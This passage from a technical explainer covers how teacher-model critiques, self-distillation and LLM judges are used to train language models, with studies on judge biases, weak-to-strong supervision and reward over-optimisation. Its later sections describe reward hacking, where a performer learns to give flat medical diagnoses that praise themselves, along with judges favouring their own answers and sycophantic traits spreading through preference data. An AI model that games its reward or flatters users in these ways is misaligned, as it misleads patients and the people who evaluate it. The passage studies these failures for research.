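$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the critique. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", holds the informed copy still during the update, so that the performer moves towards it and not the other way round. Some papers reverse the order of the two distributions.

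Suppose the reflux answer begins "This is acid reflux", and consider the word after "This is". The probabilities might be:

| Next word | Performer | Informed copy | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| acid | 0.70 | 0.14 | −1.61 |
| probably | 0.05 | 0.50 | +2.30 |
| any other word | 0.25 | 0.36 | +0.36 |

The KL divergence at this position is about 0.92. Training reduces it by making "acid" less likely and "probably" more likely, even though the performer never wrote "probably". After "This is acid", both versions give "reflux" a probability close to 1, so training changes little there.

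The last column corresponds to the advantage in reinforcement learning. Hübotter and colleagues show that self-distillation makes the same kind of update, but with a separate advantage for every possible word at every position. They tested it on programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as the feedback. After self-distillation, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% after GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Self-distillation's lead over GRPO grew with model size, probably because larger models are better at using feedback in a prompt.

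### How much the written critique helps

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used Qwen3-235B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the performer. Their version of self-distillation is closer to fine-tuning on revisions, because it trains the performer on the new answers it writes after a critique. But it weights each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are, each revision gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO, which normally subtracts the average reward of the revisions themselves, would give each a weight of zero.

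Their other method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the performer to predict the teacher's critique. The table shows each performer's scores on its first attempt, without a critique. The puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GRPO with critiques in the prompt | Text optimisation, weights unchanged | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
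|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Optimising text without changing the weights barely improved performance on the logic puzzles but came close to the best result on stories. In Ye and Benton's experiment, by contrast, rewriting the prompt did not improve the stories, so results for one prompting method may not hold for another.

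The content of the critique mattered too. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Both of their methods still used a reward, so the results show that critiques can add to a reward but don't show that they can replace it.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, asked what kind of text the informed copy should read. Their performer, Qwen3-1.7B, solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote critiques by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones. The researchers compared these step-aligned critiques with reference solutions and with GRPO. The table shows percentages on new problems, with 12 attempts at each.

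| Training | Attempts correct | Most common answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Self-distillation from a reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Self-distillation from a step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

By the first measure, the critiques beat the pass-or-fail reward by 16.11 points and the reference solutions by 5.27. Kara and Ersoy argue that the reference solutions do worse because they word even the correct steps differently. The informed copy then predicts different words throughout, so training discourages good steps along with bad ones. The same thing happened when a critique only marked a step as correct without copying it, so a critique that is clear to a person can still be poor training material.

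The reward in this comparison was a check of the final answer, not a learned reward model, and the choice of problems put it at a disadvantage. Kara and Ersoy chose problems that the performer solved in fewer than five of 16 attempts. If the performer solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, and the performer then learns nothing from that group. A learned reward model could still have ranked those eight wrong answers. The 5.27-point lead is also uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each measure.

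*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) supports their explanation with a larger analysis, which marked the errors in hundreds of wrong solutions to logic and mathematics problems. An informed copy that had read the reference solution reacted barely more to the errors than to correct passages. With a good critique, it reacted much more strongly to the errors and made the performer's wrong words less likely. Quoting the faulty sentence mostly helped it find the error, and explaining why the sentence was wrong helped it favor different words. A critique of the reflux answer should therefore quote "This is acid reflux" and explain that heart trouble can feel the same.

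### Wrong critiques and false confidence

Without a reward model, the performer can't exploit its errors, but the performer is fully exposed to errors in the critiques. If a critique wrongly says that heart trouble isn't worth mentioning, the informed copy may follow it, and the mistake is then trained into the performer's weights.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher criticise a 14-billion-parameter performer. Given 16 attempts at each hard science question, the performer found the right answer to 83.84% without critiques, 92.42% with critiques chosen because they had helped, and 83.33% with critiques chosen because they had done harm. For training, they therefore kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. With this filter, self-distillation raised the performer's score for following instructions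 from 61.60% to 68.74%. With a smaller pair of models, the gain on science questions was smaller: the score rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26%. Using this filter requires checking whether a revision is correct, which for advice about chest pain would probably take a judge or a reward model.

Some errors do little harm. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, gave the informed copy a stronger model's solutions, which ended in either right or wrong answers. On problems with images, the performer gained 3.69 points from the right solutions and 2.98 from the wrong ones. Fine-tuning directly on the same solutions gained 2.06 and 0.93 points, respectively. The reasoning in the wrong solutions was probably mostly sound, and they led to nearly the same updates as the right ones on most words.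 A wrong critique could do more harm because its mistake may be about the passage it tells the performer to change.

Correct information can also do harm, by training a performer not to express doubt when it should. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "likely" in a model's answers to mathematics problems. The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer on its own, but only 8.8 after reading a full solution, because the solution gave it the answer. Self-distillation then taught the performer to sound equally sure without having seen the solution, and its accuracy on one competition test fell by about 40%. GRPO with a correctness reward raised accuracy on the same test slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

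*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. "The patient turned out to have reflux" would therefore be a bad critique, since an informed copy that knows the diagnosis has little reason to express doubt. "Say how sure you are, and list the signs of heart trouble" reveals only what the performer could work out from the question.

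### The limit of what the performer can do once told

Self-distillation trains the performer to answer as it would after reading the critique. If the performer can't follow the critique, it learns nothing useful. Even if it can, the usual form of self-distillation may not teach it to improve, because it only corrects answers that the performer wrote without the critique.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems that the performer had failed in all 128 attempts. With helpful context, the informed copy solved many of them. Correcting the performer's own answers barely improved the performer, while training it on the informed copy's answers worked much better. Correcting the performer's own answers was the better method on problems it already solved more than 60% of the time.

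The likely reason is that the performer has to learn a new behaviour one piece at a time. Suppose the reflux answer ends after recommending an antacid. The informed copy would continue with "However", so training makes "However" more likely at that point. But the performer can't learn the warning that follows until it starts writing "However" by itself. When Hao and colleagues taught models made-up facts, the performer learned answers of four word pieces first and answers of 32 last, as this explanation predicts.

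Localised context distillation combines the two approaches. The model finds the part of the performer's answer that needs changing. The informed copy rewrites only that part, starting from the performer's own words, and the performer trains on the rewrite. In the chest-pain example, the informed copy would write the whole warning after the antacid advice. The method beat the strongest alternative by 5.65% on mathematics and 2.65% on programming, and changed the weights less.

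A performer can sometimes get past its starting ability without a teacher. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model only on its own explanations of what had gone right or wrong (*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*). Its success rate on a set of software problems rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. It also began to solve two problems that it had failed 64 times out of 64, but only 1.75% and 3.29% of the time.

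### New lessons and old abilities

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 self-distillation experiments on two models and compared them with supervised fine-tuning. They measured *acquisition*, the accuracy gained on a new task, and *retention*, the change in scores on five general benchmarks. Retention here means keeping old abilities, so it doesn't measure how long the new lesson lasts.

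Fine-tuning usually reached the highest acquisition, but when it did, retention fell by 3 to 21 points. At the same level of acquisition, 17 of 20 versions of self-distillation on one model and 14 of 20 on the other kept more of the old abilities than fine-tuning did. The researchers tried seven learning rates for fine-tuning, which partly answers Joshi and colleagues' complaint that earlier comparisons had tuned it badly.

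Some tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, contradicted what the models already did. On these tasks, training on answers written by the informed copy gained a median of 8 points more than correcting the performer's own answers, and retention was almost the same. A performer that always sounds certain may be in a similar position, since admitting doubt goes against its habit.

Results also depended on whether the informed copy stayed fixed or slowly took on the performer's new weights. On base-nine arithmetic, one model gained 42 points more with a slowly changing copy than with a fixed one, with a loss of 0.6 points of retention. If the copy changed too fast, accuracy fell to the untrained level or below. These experiments mostly gave the informed copy reference answers, so the best settings for critiques may be different.

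### When a reward model is still the better choice

| Route | What it avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revisions | A learned score to exploit | The performer copies any mistakes in the revisions |
| DPO | A separate reward model | The pairs omit the teacher's reasons and can become out of date |
| Self-distillation | Reducing the critique to one number | Every new answer needs a critique, and the performer must be able to follow it |
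| Reward model | A teacher critique for every new answer | The performer can exploit the reward model's errors |

A reward model makes most sense when the teacher's time is scarce. Ye and Benton distilled their smaller reward models from only a few thousand of the teacher's critiques, while self-distillation would have needed a critique for every new answer. This difference matters much less if the teacher is a model that is cheap to run.

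A reward model also helps when the performer occasionally writes something better than it can produce on request. Critiques may be unable to teach it to write a moving story, but if one of its 16 attempts is moving, a good reward model can pick it out and reinforce it. Similarly, a reward is more useful than written advice if the performer is too weak to act on the advice but sometimes gets the answer right by chance.

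The developer can also combine critiques with a reward, as Song and colleagues did, using the critiques to produce better answers and the reward to decide which of those answers the performer learns from. For open-ended advice, where no automatic check exists, a reward model could supply the reward. The developer could also test the reward model against human judgements before training begins, whereas critiques have to be checked one by one.

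Neither Song and colleagues nor Kara and Ersoy compared their methods with a reward model trained on the same critiques. Hao and colleagues came closer, because they beat methods including Text2Grad, which turns critiques into rewards for individual phrases. But their feedback on mathematics and programming came from reference solutions, which a developer wouldn't have for most questions about chest pain.

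## Are a teacher model's judgements good enough to learn a reward from?

A reward model learns to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes mostly average out, but the reward model learns consistent mistakes as if they were part of what makes an answer good. A developer can look for both kinds of mistake before training the performer.

### Random and systematic errors

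Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of medical answers and knows which answer in each pair is better. The better answer is the longer one in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300. Two teachers label the pairs. The noisy teacher picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random. The length-biased teacher always picks the longer answer.

| Pairs | Number | Noisy teacher: correct labels | Length-biased teacher: correct labels |
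|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 700 | 490 | 700 |
| Better answer is shorter | 300 | 210 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

Suppose two teacher models are each right 70% of the time, but one makes random errors and the other favours longer answers. Their accuracy is the same, but their labels teach different things. A reward model trained on the first teacher's labels can still learn what makes an answer better, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by seven to three whether the better answer is longer or shorter. A reward model trained on the second teacher's labels learns to prefer longer answers, and a million more labels would only strengthen that preference.

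Random errors at this rate still shrink the average signal to 40% of its size, so a reward model needs about six times as many labels to measure a slight preference equally well. But more labels do solve the problem. If eleven independent labels decide one pair by majority vote, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 labels, it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Asking one teacher the same question many times doesn't produce independent labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time but had the strongest bias towards answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

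The same tests show that a teacher's accuracy depends heavily on the task. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the labels. On MT-Bench, where people chose between chatbot answers, no judge matched more than 85.1% of their choices. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a teacher that ranks well on one benchmark may not suit another task.

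Norman and colleagues also corrected for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The best judge on MT-Bench agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, since 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out.

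### Order and length

The order of the answers shouldn't affect which one is better, so a developer can measure this bias without human labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary printed next to the article. The summaries were similar in length and quality, so verdicts would probably reverse less often for answers that differ more.

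The size of the bias also varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second answer when judging summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no such preference. Norman and colleagues measured only a small bias in Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench.

Order is the easiest of these biases to deal with. If the developer shuffles the answers, a preference for the second slot helps the careful answer as often as the flat diagnosis, so it becomes random error. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of what remains. But a developer who always puts the revision second will train a reward model to prefer revisions, whether or not they are better. Letting the judge declare a tie also helps. When Zarei and colleagues allowed ties and had the judge reason about each criterion separately, verdicts changed with the order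 44% to 65% less often.

Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better. In the same experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent or forced winner, although it was usually only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers made all summaries about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary has room for more facts.

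*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding an answer without improving it. Three judges tended to prefer the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. The judges also detected when a shorter answer was incomplete, so both length and content affected their verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they tested only one set of instructions on one kind of task.

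Trained reward models can be biased towards either shorter or longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on mathematics answers. Four were better at recognising the correct answer when it was concise, and the fifth when it was wordy. One model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was the wordy one. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours longer answers could correct the bias in the wrong direction.

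### A preference for familiar text

Models often rate their own writing highly, but the writing may deserve it. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric. In conversations with simulated patients, the effect was about half as large.

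Judges still favour their own answers even when a computer can check the criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when they had written the answer. On HealthBench, the medical test that Gunjal and colleagues used, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about sending the user to emergency care, as in the chest-pain example, were among the most affected. A panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

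Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that of 20 judges, eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard, so it checks whether the judge picks an equally capable model's wrong answer just as often. The comparison by Ansari and colleagues avoids part of this problem by holding the answer fixed, but it treats the other judges' average as the standard, and those judges could be wrong too.

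A uniform bonus for the teacher's own family should do no harm in GRPO, because the performer wrote every answer in the group. The risk is that the teacher gives higher ratings to those answers that sound more like its own. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated text they found predictable more highly than people did. A reward model trained on such ratings would push the performer towards the teacher's style, even where that style had nothing to do with admitting doubt.

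### Agreement with the user, and calibration

Suppose the user writes, "I'm sure it's only reflux." A teacher biased toward agreement would reward the flat diagnosis when a warning matters most. This problem predates AI teachers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A developer can test a teacher for this bias by having it score the same answer with and without the user's opinion in the question. The two scores should match if the opinion doesn't change the medical facts.

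A teacher is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 95% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence should be correct. If only 70% are, the reward model learns too strong a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a 95% label pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards 2.94, while a 70% label pushes it towards 0.85. The gap therefore has the right sign but is more than three times too large, so the reward may outweigh the KL penalty.

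Scores out of five or ten can be miscalibrated too, which does harm when a judge is more generous towards one kind of fault than others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released memory it had used in a busy loop. A human expert gave it 1, because the program would crash under sustained load. In another case, the judge praised code as "defensive" even though it silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the relevant code but misjudged its effect, so telling it to look more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

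Wahi also shows how easily a developer can overestimate a judge. The judge's scores exactly matched human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt. With the same prompt, exact agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, as the description implies, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. But people scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to imitate their scores labelled the rest, so some disagreements could be that model's mistakes. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is also a strict test, and the judge was off by only 0.57 points on average.

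Fifteen cases are too few to establish a judge's accuracy. Twelve matches out of 15 are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 55% to 93%, and that range doesn't account for the developer having tuned the prompt on those cases. Rewriting the rubric over four rounds didn't improve agreement on the full set, but making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same criteria, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

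### Flaws that the teacher detects but doesn't mention

A teacher may correctly give an answer a low score but fail to explain what is wrong with it. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI found that its models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at writing a critique that identified the flaw. This gap didn't appear to shrink in larger models. Still, people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries, and spotted deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them.

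If this gap is large, turning critiques into rewards loses information at the first step. The teacher might detect that the reflux answer is dangerous but criticise only its tone, and a reward model trained on that critique would learn about tone. A score could carry some of the missing information, but it wouldn't show why the answer was bad.

Later experiments suggest that developers can narrow the gap between the flaws a teacher detects and the flaws it states, though they mostly measure it indirectly. Xie and colleagues rewarded critiques that worked, and Yu and colleagues discarded critiques whose scores contradicted known preferences. Both methods helped. In Ye and Benton's experiments, adding the scores to the written feedback brought no improvement, so anything the teacher left unsaid seems to have mattered little in those experiments. None of these results shows that current teachers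 state every flaw they detect. A developer can look for the gap by asking for the score and the critique separately, then examining answers that received low scores but no serious criticism.

### Teachers weaker than the performer

As performers improve, developers may have to train them with teachers weaker than they are. Researchers study this through *weak-to-strong training*, in which a small model supervises a larger one. The larger model can end up better than its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge, and the weak labels may only need to show it which knowledge to use. It can surpass its teacher most easily if the teacher's errors are random. If the errors follow a pattern the larger model can recognise, it may learn the pattern too.

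In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this on preference labels, the data that reward models learn from. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat answers was better, and a student with 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The student would have been more accurate than its teacher if it had learned from correct labels, and the team measured how much of that gap it closed with the teacher's labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

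One of the agents' methods treats a weak label as evidence about the right answer. It combines the label with the strong model's own opinion using Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid f)=\frac{P(f\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(f\mid y')\,P(y')}$$

Here $y$ is the correct verdict, $f$ is the teacher's verdict, $P(y)$ is the probability the strong model initially gives each verdict, and $P(f\mid y)$ describes how often the teacher makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the strong model gives the careful answer a 60% chance of being better, but a teacher that is right 70% of the time picks the flat diagnosis. The formula lowers the careful answer's chance to 39%. If the teacher were right only 55% of the time, the chance would be 55%, so the formula would still favour the careful answer. The method estimates the teacher's error rates for different kinds of examples, trains the student on the corrected labels, then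 uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again. It closed 78% of the gap.

These results are less encouraging for real training than they look. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct labels. A developer training a performer beyond its teacher's ability wouldn't have those labels for choosing the best method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

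A weak teacher may be more useful as a critic than as a judge. A teacher that doesn't know about heart trouble could still help a performer that does by asking, "Have you considered other causes?" Jin and colleagues tested this with competition mathematics. The small Qwen model solved 40% of the problems on its first try, and the larger one solved 71.67%. After reading the small model's critiques, the larger one solved 75%. The gain was only two problems out of 60, but it shows that a critic that can't solve most problems doesn't necessarily make a better solver worse.

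Their gains on following instructions were larger but harder to interpret. The strong model's score rose from 61.61% to 72.11% after one weak critique and revision. Even critiques that the researchers had selected for causing harm elsewhere raised it to 68.29%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having a second try, but the comparison didn't include a revision without a critique, which would have tested this.

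A reward model can't use a vague hint in the same way. It has to be trained on judgements of which answer is better, and the weak teacher may be unable to make them. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which strong models behaved as intended on questions within their weak supervisors' knowledge, but not on others. For a performer with more medical knowledge than its teacher, written advice may therefore be safer than a reward built from the teacher's verdicts.

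### Can the teacher pass on its own traits?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, which they called *subliminal learning*. A model that preferred a particular animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal. A teacher that only scores the performer's own answers might seem to avoid this problem, since the performer isn't trained on the teacher's text.

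Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that choices between two answers can pass on a hidden preference. A neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it prompted to love cats chose between them. After DPO training on those choices, the student's preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.87 points lower. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. However, the researchers made the hidden preference unusually prominent by choosing the lists whose probability the cat prompt had changed most, whereas a normal teacher would choose mainly for quality.

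Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a setup closer to ordinary reward training. Small performers wrote invented words or numbers and learned through GRPO from a judge's complete score. The judge's favourite animal measurably affected the performer in 17 of 48 settings, but the effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the performer's actual answers rarely changed. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites. Some judges that favoured rudeness or harshness also shifted how the performer described itself, though in some settings the shift went against the judge's preference.

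The judge in that experiment scored each text by the probability it assigned to that text. A written score such as "7 out of 10" from an ordinary teacher carries much less information about the teacher, and Magistrali and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of judges that write their verdicts. Neither study put a trained reward model between the judge and the performer. Hidden traits can pass through preferences and scores, but it isn't yet clear how much they do so in normal training.

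Choosing a teacher from another model family may reduce the risk. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and performer came from different families. They explain that the judge's preference still affects which texts it favours, but those texts don't move this performer in the same direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used one model's scores to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, looking for pairs that a prompt for sycophancy or misalignment would favour. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the unwanted trait, even in different models. A developer who filters training data by a teacher's scores could do something similar by accident.

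Checking the text for harmful content may not catch the problem either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students that learned from a misaligned teacher's word probabilities became misaligned even when a well-behaved model had written the text.

### Correcting AI labels with human labels

Human labels have many of the same faults. Liu, Shi and Sun describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. Zarei and colleagues cite studies in which people also preferred longer summaries and scored identical summaries inconsistently. Mistakes can also enter after people have given their labels. In one of Wahi's systems, a software error reversed some human verdicts on contracts, and an automatic prompt optimiser then deleted correct tax rules to match the reversed verdicts.

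The developer doesn't have to choose between a few human labels and many AI labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the AI labels for quantity and the human labels to measure the AI's average error. To estimate how often people would prefer the longer of two answers, the developer calculates

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

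Here $f$ is 1 if the teacher prefers the longer answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $h$ is defined the same way for a person's choice. The first average covers $N$ pairs that only the teacher has labelled, and the second covers $n$ randomly chosen pairs that both the teacher and a person have labelled.

Suppose the teacher prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, labelled by both the teacher and people, the teacher prefers the longer answer 280 times and people prefer it 248 times. The teacher favours the longer answer 8 points too often, so the corrected estimate of how often people prefer it is 62%. If the teacher and the people disagreed on 40 of the 400 pairs, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 human labels alone. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take about 920 of them.

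The saving depends on how well the teacher predicts human choices. With 100 disagreements and the same 8-point bias, the standard error would be 2.5 points, slightly larger than without the teacher. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the teacher's labels less weight when they predict human choices poorly.

The same correction works for training a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i,f_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x_j,h_j)-\ell(x_j,f_j)\big]$$

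Here $x$ is a question with its two answers, and $\ell$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the label beside it. On average, this equals the loss the developer would get if people labelled every pair. The bracket is zero when the person and the teacher agree, and otherwise pushes the reward model towards the person's choice. In this example, each pair in the human sample has 25 times the weight of a pair only the teacher labelled. A large reward model could memorise the 40 disagreements, so the developer needs to keep some human labels aside for testing.

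The correction works best for errors common enough to appear in the human sample. If chest pain comes up in 1% of the questions, a random sample of 400 pairs will contain about four examples, too few to show that the teacher overlooks heart trouble. The developer can ask doctors to label more of those cases, then give them less weight so that they don't distort the average. Even then, the method corrects the teacher only towards what the doctors prefer. If they also favour long or confident answers, the reward model will score such answers higher.

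## What happens when the performer is trained hard against the teacher's judgements?

Reinforcement learning tends to find the answers that the teacher overrates, because it generates tens of thousands of new answers and makes the best-scoring ones more common. Testing the teacher before training shows only its mistakes on the answers collected for the test. A teacher that misjudges one in fifty of those answers looks excellent, but it will be wrong most of the time if the performer learns to write mostly the kind of answer it misjudges.

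### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when over-optimisation begins, the point at which a higher reward-model score no longer means a better output. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised performers against the smaller models and used the gold model only to check the results.

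They did this both with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the performer writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting performer, these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

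Here $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull the score back down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. By a divergence of 55 the performer is no better than when it started, and after that it is worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. If $b$ falls to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20. A better reward model therefore allows more useful training, but the gold score still falls eventually.

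A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far can a developer safely train with a given number of labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They applied the pressure by selecting or reweighting answers. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

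$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly the logarithm of $M$, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000, so ten times as many labels raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 12%. These figures aren't settings to copy, because the exact limit also depends on how much a comparison on one question reveals about another. But they suggest that buying more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make longer training safe.

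### Bias, noise and what training finds

A simple model explains why training finds some of a judge's errors and not others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias for or against features of the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

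Suppose a careful answer about chest pain has a true quality of 0.7, and a flat diagnosis of reflux has a true quality of 0.4. The diagnosis ends with the claim that it is "thorough and medically sound", and the judge overrates such answers by 0.4. The judge therefore gives the careful answer 0.7 and the flat diagnosis 0.8. Random errors in the scores mostly average out over training, but this bias remains, so the performer learns to give flat diagnoses and praise them.

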